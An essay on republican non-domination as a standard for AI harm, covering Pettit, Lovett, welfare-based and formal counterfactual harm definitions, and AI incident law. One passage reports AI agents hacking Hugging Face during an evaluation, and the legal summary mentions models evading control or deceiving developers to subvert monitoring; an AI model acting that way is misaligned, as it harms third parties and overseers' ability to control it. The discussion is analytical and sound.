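# Non-domination as a standard for judging harm from AI systems

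## What domination is, and why it might be a test of harm

In political philosophy, domination is the condition of being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Republicanism, a tradition dating back to the Roman republic, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Its present-day defenders call their ideal non-domination, by which they mean adequate security against any such power. They developed it with slaves, subjects, wives and employees in mind. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the people who build and run AI systems may acquire a great deal of power over others without injuring anyone in the ordinary sense. The question is whether being subject to that power is already a serious harm, or whether harm begins only when someone's life goes worse.

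The standard case in discussions of domination is a kindly slave owner. The law lets him treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and he could whip them on a whim, but he is well-meaning and leaves them alone. One enslaved woman in his household spends her days as she likes, and he never gives her orders or hits her. The question is whether she is free.

One respectable account of freedom comes from *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin's (1958) inaugural lecture at Oxford. Berlin held that in one central sense people are free to the degree that nobody interferes with what they do. By interference he meant deliberate obstruction by other human beings, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air lacks an ability, not a liberty. He accepted that the subjects of a "liberal-minded despot" could be free in this sense if the despot left them plenty of room to act, because who governs people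 is a separate question from how far government interferes with them. By the same reasoning, the enslaved woman is free for as long as her master is in the mood to leave her alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* works through several other conclusions that are harder to accept. On this view, a kind master's slaves are freer than a brutal master's. A slave who learns to please her master, and so suffers less interference each year, becomes freer each year, though his power over her has not changed. A colony that an empire barely governs loses freedom when it wins independence and sets up a government that interferes more. These conclusions are not contradictory, and a convinced follower of Berlin can accept them. But most people would say that the slave has improved her life without becoming freer. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not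 its mere incidents—that I hated".

On the republican account, the enslaved woman is unfree throughout, because whatever she does, she does with her master's permission. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop this account, argues for it in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) by extending Berlin's image of doors. Berlin compared options to doors and held that in a free choice all of them must be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but may shut any of them at his discretion, so whichever door people take, they take it because he lets them. The argument has particular force against Berlin, because he had already agreed that people can't become free by adapting their wishes to their prison, and it is hard to see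 why winning a jailer's favor would free them either.

This does not commit republicans to Berlin's other concept, "positive" liberty, which means being one's own master. Berlin distrusted that ideal because rulers can coerce people in the name of what their "real" selves would want. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he said its adherents hardly mind how much control they live under, provided that they or their representatives do the controlling. Non-domination requires only that nobody else be one's master, so it does not depend on self-mastery or a higher self.

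### Pettit's definition

Much of the later debate, including Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), starts from the definition in Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). On this definition, one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has (1) a capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in certain choices open to the other. Domination therefore comes in degrees.

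*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) illustrates how the clauses work together with the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time she lets him say what he likes, and he does.

The first clause requires only a capacity. An employer who has never fired anyone over politics still meets it if she could do so tomorrow. The capacity must be more or less ready for use, and she must know she has it, because she cannot use at will a power she doesn't know about. The worker doesn't need to know about it for the clause to be met. If he discovers years later what his contract allowed, he can rightly conclude that he was less free then than he thought.

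In this literature, interference means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. Dismissing the worker replaces an option, because "write to the newspaper" becomes "write to the newspaper and lose the job", which is a different option for anyone who needs the job. Lying to him about what the law permits him to write would misrepresent an option. Offering him a bonus for keeping quiet would not be interference, as long as he could turn it down, because it would add an option and leave the old ones in place.

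Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it more or less at will, because nothing outside the holder reliably checks it. Pettit uses the word descriptively, so an employer with unchecked power to dismiss workers has arbitrary power even if she only ever dismisses them for excellent reasons. Her power would be less arbitrary if a tribunal could reverse her decisions, but not if she just privately resolved to be fair. The worker's exit cost, meaning what he would lose by leaving, also affects how much power she has over him.

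Gädeke describes the combined effect using a notation from Pettit. Under the employer's power, the worker's options x, y and z become x*, y* and z*, where the star means "if the employer allows". The star applies to every option, including those the employer approves of.

The third clause limits the complaint to certain choices, and Pettit has since said more about which. In his 2026 paper, domination is plainly objectionable when it reaches into the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living as an equal in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving and working. Even in these choices, people need only enough security from one another to pass what he calls the eyeball test, which is whether they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid man who fears a powerless neighbour is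 not dominated by him, while a worker who fears nobody may still be dominated by a boss who could ruin her.

### Is it only a matter of probability?

Defenders of non-interference have a reply to the case of the kindly master. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) traces one version of it to Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. They argue that a kindly master's slave is less free because she is more likely to suffer interference. She would suffer it if she stopped behaving submissively, and people with masters are generally more likely to suffer it than people without. The drawback is that this makes the link between slavery and unfreedom a matter of probability, whereas Pettit thinks it follows from the nature of the relationship.

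Goldwater, who also wants to keep freedom as non-interference, thinks they need not make this concession. He argues that a prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still all day, since it closes off choices whether or not he tries to leave, and that a law interferes with citizens who never break it. By the same reasoning, slavery interferes with every slave all the time, so there can be no master who does not interfere. If he is right, republicans lose their favourite counterexample, though the woman remains unfree. His argument is most convincing where a standing rule or a wall closes off an option. It is less convincing for an employer who could fire a worker for his opinions but would in fact put up with any of them, because that worker has every option open and can complain only of the employer's power to close them.

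In a 2026 paper, Pettit traces the remaining dispute to two reasons for concern that someone has when living under another's power. The probability-based reason grows or shrinks with the chance of interference, while the power-based reason persists whatever the chance. Someone who recognises only the first can be satisfied if the master's character improves, but a republican wants the master to have less power. The disagreement matters a good deal for AI, because a company may have an excellent record and still be able to do largely as it likes to the people who depend on its systems.

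### From Rome to the present

The Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship between a *dominus*, or master, and a *servus*, or slave, who depended on the master's will. A *liber*, or free person, could act within a standard range of choices under the protection of law, whatever anyone else wished. Machiavelli took up this way of thinking in Renaissance Italy, as did Milton, Harrington and Sidney in England. In *Just freedom*, published in Prospect, Pettit says it developed most fully in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England. Joseph Priestley applied it to the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, writing that the same power that let the people of England make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last. Jeremy Bentham held instead that all coercive laws take away liberty as far as they go. His view became a foundation of classical liberalism, and Berlin's lecture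 belongs to that line. Quentin Skinner's historical scholarship and Pettit's political theory revived the older idea of freedom, and both men thought freedom as non-interference inadequate. Historians still argue about who belongs in the tradition and how to read its members.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains a Roman distinction that modern theory has kept, between *dominium*, which is domination by private parties, and *imperium*, which is domination by the state. A firm that can cut people off at whim from a service they cannot do without has *dominium* over them, and a police force that answers to nobody for its use of face recognition has *imperium*. The usual remedy for *dominium* is a state strong enough to restrain private power, but such a state can dominate too. Pettit's solution is to give citizens an equal share in controlling what the state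 does. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether they have it: people on the losing side of a law should have reason to think they were unlucky, and no reason to think the result reflects a will hostile or indifferent to them. Rules that place AI companies under a regulator can therefore reduce *dominium* and enlarge *imperium*, depending on who controls the regulator.

### Domination as a harm

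So far this is a theory of freedom, not a theory of harm. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A harm is a setback to someone that gives others a reason to prevent it or to answer for it. On the welfare account of harm, an event harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Imagine that the kindly master had lost his legal powers overnight without anyone noticing, and that the enslaved woman's days had gone on just as before. It is then hard to identify any welfare she lost because of his powers, unless security is itself a part of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that a reform that weakens the master makes his slaves freer, but that whether it also raises their well-being, all things considered, is a further question.

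AI usually involves more parties than a master and a slave. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction. The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model, and the operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the system. A hospital that uses a bought-in model to manage its waiting lists is therefore an operator, not a developer. Philosophers use "agent" more broadly. Pettit applies it to anything that can reliably bring about a goal across changing circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings, and this includes states and companies. On his view the dominating party is always an agent, but it does not follow that an AI agent can dominate people rather than serve an operator who does.

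The situation of some warehouse and delivery workers is already hard to fit into these categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Yanis Varoufakis, describes algorithms that assign workloads, set efficiency standards, and penalise workers who miss them with fewer paid hours or even dismissal. The workers typically have no way to contest the outcome. A worker who always meets the standard may be no worse off than he would have been under a human supervisor, yet his livelihood depends on a power he cannot question. If that is domination, either someone must be identified as holding the power, or the domination is structural, which theorists attribute to institutions, markets or norms rather than to an identifiable agent. Pettit accepts that such structures make domination by agents likely, but he does not regard the structures themselves as dominating.

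The claim that non-domination is a standard for judging harm has a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest claim is that domination is one kind of harm among others, such as injury, fraud and impoverishment. The ambitious claim is that domination is the test of which harms are serious, so an AI system does people serious harm if and only if it subjects them to unchecked power. The rest of the discussion treats the two claims separately because they depend on different evidence. One convincing case of domination that is bad for someone without lowering their welfare would establish the modest claim, and the kindly master may already be such a case. The ambitious claim would be refuted if even one serious harm involved no domination.

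Republicans disagree about how much the ideal of non-domination can justify. Pettit says that it is not the only value in ethics or politics, but that it may be the only one political philosophy needs, since a sound theory of the just state can rest on it alone. His claim is about what states owe their citizens, so applying it to harms from AI takes a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for any such argument by imagining a community where rules govern life down to the tiniest detail. Everybody knows the rules and nobody can bend them, so nobody has arbitrary power, but the rules leave so little individual choice that few people would want to live there.

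## Harm as a loss of welfare

Philosophers who write about harm usually start from welfare, not from power. The view that most of them discuss, whether to defend it or to attack it, is the counterfactual comparative account, a more exact form of the welfare account of harm. Hanna, in *Harm*, puts it in terms of possible worlds: an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest world is the one that differs from ours as little as the event's absence allows. The size of the harm follows by subtraction:

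*harm of an event to a person = her welfare without the event − her welfare with it*

when the result is positive, and zero otherwise. A negative result means that the event benefited her. The account can explain, among other things, how death harms someone who feels nothing once dead, since it deprives her of good years that she would otherwise have had.

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. For example, a footballer might twist her ankle while scoring a goal that earns her a bonus. She may be better off overall for having scored, but the twisted ankle is still a *pro tanto* harm.

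The account has well-known trouble with cases in which something else would have caused the same loss. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for the rebel camp next door and bombs it. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway, so the bombing leaves nobody worse off, yet it seems absurd to deny that it harmed them. The account also has trouble with omissions, since a man who doesn't give his neighbour a car leaves the neighbour worse off than if he had, but hasn't harmed him. Hanna thinks the account can survive both kinds of case. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, thinks the counterexamples appear fatal and calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace.

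Other theorists still define harm as a loss of welfare but change what the person's welfare is compared with. On the causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a variant with a historical baseline, which compares the person with how she was before rather than with how she would have been. This baseline doesn't count the enslaved woman with the kindly master as harmed, because her days are as good as they were last year. Whether a welfare account counts her as harmed depends on what it includes in welfare, and changing the baseline doesn't settle that.

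### Formal definitions for AI systems

Some AI researchers took up the counterfactual account because a machine that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition it can calculate with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a system that compares only survival rates can't tell them apart. Doctors avoid the second treatment because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. It therefore has a 10% chance of killing someone who would have lived, a risk the first treatment doesn't carry.

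To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what a person got with what she would have got if the system had taken some default action, such as giving a placebo. Leaving out background conditions, the harm of an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is

*h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(default, y\*) − U(a, y)}*

The sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that the default might have produced, *P* is the probability of each given what actually happened, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" stops cases in which she would have done worse from cancelling out cases in which she would have done better. A matching formula counts the cases in which she would have done worse as benefit. For a future risk, the expected harm is the average of *h* over the outcomes the action might have.

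They then prove that the expected gain from an action, relative to the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximises expected welfare will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Designers who want a more cautious system can subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse to harm the system should be. These calculations require a causal model of the situation, because one cannot tell from outcome statistics alone what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

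Beckers and colleagues define harm as causing a person's utility to fall below a default level. Their notion of causation allows some facts to be held fixed while the action varies, which is how they deal with cases like the drone's. If the fact that the rebels killed no one is held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing. The formal definition does not set the default level, and people may disagree about it. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Handing control to its driver, Bob, takes 10 seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob did well compared with the collision, but badly compared with the clever swerve he says he would have made. Beckers and colleagues consider it a merit of their definition that it shows such disputes to be about the default.

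The same three researchers extended the definition to degrees and probabilities of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), where they warn that adding up everyone's expected harm can misrepresent the harm to a society. In 2023 Sarvet and Stensrud compared definitions of harm for personalised medicine and argued that the choice between them affects which decisions count as right. These writers differ over causation, baselines and aggregation, but they all judge harm by how good the outcome is for someone.

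### An account that a company can freeze

Suppose a company's AI system manages a woman's bank account, paying her bills and moving her savings. The company can freeze the account at will, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision. The service adds 5 units a year to her welfare. A freeze would reduce her welfare by 50 units, and there is a 1% chance of one each year. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so her net expected gain is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 units a year.

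The definitions in *Counterfactual harm* give the same total. If the default is no service, she ends up 45 units worse off than the default in a year with a freeze and 5 units better off in any other year. Her expected harm is 0.45, her expected benefit is 4.95, and the difference is 4.5.

Now cut the chance of a freeze to 0.01%.

| Yearly chance of a freeze | Expected loss from freezes | Net expected gain | Can the company freeze the account at will? |
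|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 4.995 | Yes |

The expected loss is now almost zero, perhaps only because the company has hired kinder managers. The company's power has not changed, so on Pettit's definition the woman is as dominated as before.

Weighting harm more heavily doesn't solve the problem. At a 1% risk, a unit of harm would have to count 11 times as much as a unit of benefit for her to be better off without the service. At 0.01% it would have to count more than 1,100 times as much, and as the risk approaches zero no fixed weight is large enough. Looking at all the customers together doesn't help much either. With ten million customers, a 0.01% risk means about a thousand freezes a year, which a regulator ought to notice. But a count of freezes leaves out the other 9,999,000 customers, who are subject to the same power.

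### Can welfare account for the power?

A welfare theorist can say that living under such a power is unpleasant and makes people careful. The woman may lie awake worrying about her money. She may decide against posting a complaint about the company or giving to a campaign it dislikes, and she may pay for a second account elsewhere. Suppose the worry, self-censorship and precautions lower her welfare by 3 units a year. At a 1% risk, her net gain drops from 4.5 to 1.5. If the risk then falls but she doesn't believe it has, she still loses most of those 3 units.

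This covers many real cases, since people who depend on somebody's favour often know it. It fails if a customer never reads the terms and doesn't know that the company can freeze her account. A company would then do its customers less harm by hiding its power than by disclosing it, and if they found out, it could undo the harm with a reassuring advertisement. Someone who fears a company with no power over her also suffers just as much. The fear is a real loss of welfare, but it depends on what people believe about the power and not on the power itself.

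A better reply is that nobody should believe the 0.01% forecast. It is based on the company's record, so it assumes that the company will stay as it is. But a new owner or a hacker can take over unchecked power, or a government can pressure whoever holds it, and the woman has no protection. If there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that control passes to somebody who would freeze one account in ten that year, that alone adds 0.1 units to her expected loss, twenty times the original 0.005. Small yearly risks also accumulate. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a freeze becomes about 26% over thirty years. A careful forecaster will therefore often want the same outside check on the company that a republican wants, without accepting any republican claims about freedom.

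The welfare theorist's most useful practical contribution may be to treat unchecked power as evidence of what is likely to happen. But this gives no ground for complaint against a holder of power who really is reliable. If the 0.01% already includes the chances of a sale, a hack and political pressure, the forecaster has almost nothing left to count. Carter and Kramer's defence of non-interference faced the same difficulty with the kindly master. The welfare theorist can fairly answer that such reliable holders appear mostly in philosophers' examples, and that people's reactions to those examples may come from long experience of unreliable holders.

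The remaining reply is that control over one's own life is itself part of welfare. Whether this is true depends on the theory of welfare. On experience theories, only how a life feels from the inside counts. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, whether or not she finds out. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), built his account on informed desires but arrived at a list of goods that an objective-list theorist could adopt. The list includes autonomy and liberty, along with accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships.

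Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A man who fasts and a man who starves eat equally little, but only the man who fasts could have eaten, so Sen considers him much better placed. One of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities is control over one's political and material environment, which includes being able to hold property on equal terms with others.

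On views of this kind, the company's power might make the woman worse off even if she never hears of it and the company never uses it, depending on how the theory describes what she is missing. If a capability is whatever she is able to do, she still has her capabilities, because she can pay her rent, save, and give her money away, and will almost certainly be able to next year. Sen recognized this problem in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he imagines a disabled person who can leave the house only with help. In one version volunteers always provide it out of goodwill, and in another paid servants have to provide it on command. The person can go out whenever she likes in both versions, so on Sen's view her capabilities are much the same. A republican would say that she is not free with the volunteers because she depends on their goodwill. Sen thought this difference was real, and he concluded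 that there was room for both ideas rather than that capability already contained the republican one.

A welfare theorist can instead put security against other people's unchecked power directly on the list. Lacking it then lowers the woman's welfare by some amount, *c*, every year. Her net gain is 4.5 − *c* at the higher risk and 4.995 − *c* at the lower one, and *c* does not shrink as the company becomes more reliable or better at keeping secrets. This works, but the theorist thereby concedes the modest claim, that domination is one kind of harm among others. The theorist does not concede the ambitious claim, because other goods can still outweigh *c*. If *c* is 2, she gains 2.995 units at the lower risk and is not harmed overall. A republican who treats security in the basic liberties as a threshold that everyone must reach, as in Pettit's eyeball test, would not let a better bill-paying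 service make up for falling below it.

So each reply fails under a different condition, and a single case can meet all of them. Suppose the woman doesn't know about the company's power, the company is reliable, and welfare consists only of experience. Then she has no fear, there is almost no risk, and control doesn't matter in itself, so she loses no measurable welfare. On a desire theory she also loses nothing, unless she wants independence from other people's goodwill. If she does, the company's power frustrates that desire even if she doesn't know about it, a loss that an experience theory doesn't count. But a contented customer who has never thought about the matter has no such desire. And one who does want independence could escape the harm by ceasing to want it, much as Berlin's prisoner might claim to free himself by coming to like prison.

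The welfare theorist can accept all this and say that nothing bad has happened to the woman. That position is coherent, and the example refutes it only if we assume that she has a complaint. Someone who is sure that only experience matters will reject that assumption and conclude that unused power is harmless. The example does show that expected loss and power don't always change together. A test of AI harm that only forecasts losses will therefore miss changes in power, except where the power leads to losses or welfare includes security against it.

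### What the law counts as serious harm

Lawmakers have also had to define harm, and California's main AI safety law defines it almost entirely as injury and damage. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

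The enacted text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

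- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item, evading control, meets the definition only where it threatens deaths, injuries or losses on that scale, even though it looks like a concern about power.

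Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most types of incident count only if harm has already happened. They include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For these last two, one injured person is enough. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. This counts even if nobody has been harmed, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it matters as a warning of deaths or losses to come.

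A case tested these thresholds within months. In July 2026, AI agents built on two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). SB 53 requires a state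 department to recommend yearly updates, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers, but not to the thresholds for deaths and damage.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The last of these goes beyond the welfare account. Suppose an AI system unlawfully rejects a job applicant because of her ethnic origin, and she would not have got the job anyway. She may be no worse off than she would otherwise have been, but the system has led to an infringement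 of her rights. The reach of this part of the definition is uncertain because, as DLA Piper points out, the act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

The definition has applied since February 2025, when the act's opening chapters took effect, but the duties to report took effect later. The chapter on general-purpose models, which requires makers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents, has applied since August 2025 (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the act, but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed the hack to the EU's AI Office.

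Article 73 places a separate reporting duty on providers of "high-risk" systems. It applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, it is unclear which providers Article 73 binds in practice.

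From 2 December 2026, the same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The legislators justify the ban by citing the victims' dignity, personal autonomy and private life as well as psychological harm. Like Griffin, they count some losses even if the person does not feel them.

The EU's definition of a serious incident still requires something to happen. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, so if the company froze the woman's account and refused to let her contest it, that might infringe her rights even if she lost little from the freeze. But if the company has the power to freeze her account and never uses it, it has no incident to report under either law.

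## When power is arbitrary and hard to escape

A regulator who wanted to act on the company's unused power to freeze the woman's account would have to explain what is wrong with that power, since every bank can freeze accounts and courts sometimes order banks to do so. Republican political theorists object to power that is arbitrary and hard to escape. They have argued for nearly thirty years about what those words mean, and the answer affects which safeguards would help her.

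### What counts as interference

Without using force, the company could remove the woman's option of paying the rent by freezing her account, replace it by charging a large fee for each payment, or misrepresent it by falsely telling her that her landlord's account had closed. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, so designers who leave certain payees off a payment app's menu may be interfering with its users. He counts both lies and manipulation as misrepresentation.

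Some changes are too slight to count as interference. If a company switches off payments in its phone app but keeps them on its website, a customer has lost an option only if the difference matters. Pettit similarly treats sending a newspaper a letter or an email as normally one option in two forms. Welcome changes, however, can be interference. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit points out that an offer someone can't refuse reduces her freedom just as a penalty would. A company that moves a customer's savings into a better account without letting her refuse has therefore interfered with her, even if she is happy with the change.

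Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that only removing an option makes someone unfree. They can still explain what is wrong with the fee, because it stops the woman from paying her rent and keeping the rest of her money. A further dispute is about knowledge. Philippe Van Parijs holds that someone can interfere without knowing it, and Pettit disagrees. On Pettit's view, a power cut that locks the woman out of her account for a weekend does not interfere with her, though it reduces what she is able to do. (Whether an AI system could itself hold a power to interfere is a separate question.)

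### What makes power arbitrary

Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. "Arbitrary" is used to describe the power in the first phrase and to criticise the interference in the second. An employer who can dismiss workers at will but does so only for excellent reasons has an arbitrary power, although none of her dismissals is arbitrary. Conversely, if a court must approve every freeze a company imposes, and a foolish judge approves one for a silly reason, that freeze is arbitrary in the everyday sense, but the company had no arbitrary power to impose it.

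Pettit thinks critics who miss this distinction wrongly take the republican definition of freedom to depend on moral judgments. If it did, nobody could say whether the woman was dominated without first settling which reasons for freezing an account are good. Under the republican definition, two people who disagree about the reasons can still agree about whether anyone could have stopped the company.

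Power can involve discretion without being arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to which Congress has delegated considerable discretion. The bank's power need not be arbitrary as long as it has to answer to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. A commercial bank's fraud team also needs discretion, since no rulebook can anticipate every fraud.

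Pettit and his main rival on this point, Frank Lovett, agree that the check on power must come from outside its holder but disagree about what kind of check is enough. In his 1997 book, Pettit held that power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. Critics asked which interests he meant. If he meant whatever is truly good for people, the definition would depend on moral judgments after all. Blunt explains in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (2015) that Pettit answered by choosing "avowal-ready" interests over "avowal-worthy" ones, meaning the interests people are ready to state, whether or not they ought to have them.

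By 2012 Pettit preferred to speak of control. On this account, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. He illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but only on her instructions, so his power over her isn't arbitrary. The same is true of a bank's power over a customer who asks it to block her payments to casinos and to lift the block only on a day's notice.

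Lovett's encyclopedia entry treats this as a change of wording rather than of view, but the two formulas can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a regulator surveys bank customers every year and forces the company to give them what they say they want, although neither they nor their representatives have any influence over the regulator. The company's power isn't arbitrary on the 1997 formula, because it has to track its customers' avowed interests, but it is arbitrary on the 2012 formula, because the customers control nothing. Pettit could reply that a regulator who is free to stop asking doesn't reliably force the company to do anything. That seems right, but it implies that control was what mattered all along.

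In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett (2012) argued against Pettit that arbitrariness depends on procedure, not substance. On the version he set out in a 2010 book, power is not arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The people subject to the power don't need to have written the rules or be able to change them. But the constraints must be robust enough to hold if circumstances change a good deal, so a rule that the powerful follow only while it suits them doesn't qualify.

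In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), Lovett broadened the account so that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might help. He also stopped using the word "arbitrary". Effert (2024) gives Lovett's two reasons in *Lovett, Frank*, a review of the book. The word can suggest unpredictability or unfairness, neither of which is the concern, and it draws attention to how people use their power, while republicans worry about their having it at all. Lovett now says that someone's choice is dominated to the extent that another agent has an uncontrolled ability to frustrate it intentionally.

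### Privileges written into law

Lovett tested his account on a hard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. One group in a society has power over the others and uses it freely for its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge the group's position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees because the rules will still favour it, so it has little to lose.

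Under both of Pettit's formulas, the subordinate groups are still dominated, because nothing forces the powerful group to track their interests and they have no control over that group. Lovett's 2010 account implies that they are not dominated, provided the rules actually bind the powerful group. He said that even apartheid in South Africa, or the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, might not be systems of domination in a possible world where officials strictly followed explicit rules. They would still be oppressive, but for reasons other than domination.

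Most people will find this hard to accept, and Lovett gave two replies. First, domination is not the only thing wrong with societies. The concept becomes less useful if it has to cover every injustice, and we can just call legal privileges "unfair". Second, if domination simply means a lack of democratic control, then the claim that democracy reduces domination is true by definition. Lovett wanted it to be a discovery about politics that someone could argue for with evidence.

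Blunt was not persuaded. He imagines a gunman who stops a passer-by and demands his wallet. The gunman has brought an accomplice, who will hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots after getting the wallet. The rule is public, and somebody other than the gunman enforces it, so the passer-by can plan with some confidence. Blunt thinks it would be strange to say that the accomplice has ended the domination. The accomplice is arguably a weak constraint, since he and the gunman could drop the rule whenever they liked. But even if he would enforce it whatever the gunman wanted, the passer-by would still have a complaint, because the gunman made the rule and the passer-by had no say in it.

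This suggests that we should ask separately who applies the rules and who makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, drawing on the philosopher Christopher McCammon, describes a society whose rules let people harass a certain man by putting him in the stocks but not by whipping him. Each tormentor has less power than before, because none of them can now decide alone what to do to him. But if they wrote the rule together without consulting him, they still have that power as a group. Lovett was right that codified privileges protect people from individual members of the privileged group, but the group keeps its own power, which Pettit's formulas capture.

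By 2022 Lovett had moved closer to the same conclusion. Effert reports that Lovett now thinks the power to make and change law is a form of domination, though law itself is not. On this view, a privileged group that can rewrite its own privileges dominates everyone else, even if it fully obeys the current law. Lovett still disagrees with Pettit about democracy. Pettit thinks the law would not dominate citizens who shared control of it equally. Lovett thinks law-making power always involves some domination, because even in a perfect democracy a majority can change the rules for everyone else.

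### The cost of leaving

In his 2010 book, Lovett added a condition missing from Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. The weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning that leaving would be hard, though not necessarily impossible. As Blunt puts the condition, the burden of leaving must be unreasonably high. An employee who could easily find an equally good job depends very little on her employer, probably too little to be dominated.

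Being hard to escape may not be a separate condition from having power. The political theorist Pamela Pansardi suggested in 2013 that one party's power may just be its control over resources that the other can't get elsewhere. If she is right, an employer whose workers can easily leave has little power over them in the first place, rather than power that falls short of domination because they can leave.

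Threats seem to bear this out. Suppose the company tells the woman to delete a complaint about it or lose access to her account. She can give in, move to another bank, or stay and put up with the freeze. In the earlier example a freeze cost her 50 units of welfare. If moving would cost her 40 and she is sure the company means what it says, she will give in to any demand that costs her less than 40. If moving would cost her 1, she will give in only to demands that cost her less than 1. In general,

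*the most a threat can extract = the smaller of the cost of the freeze and the cost of leaving*

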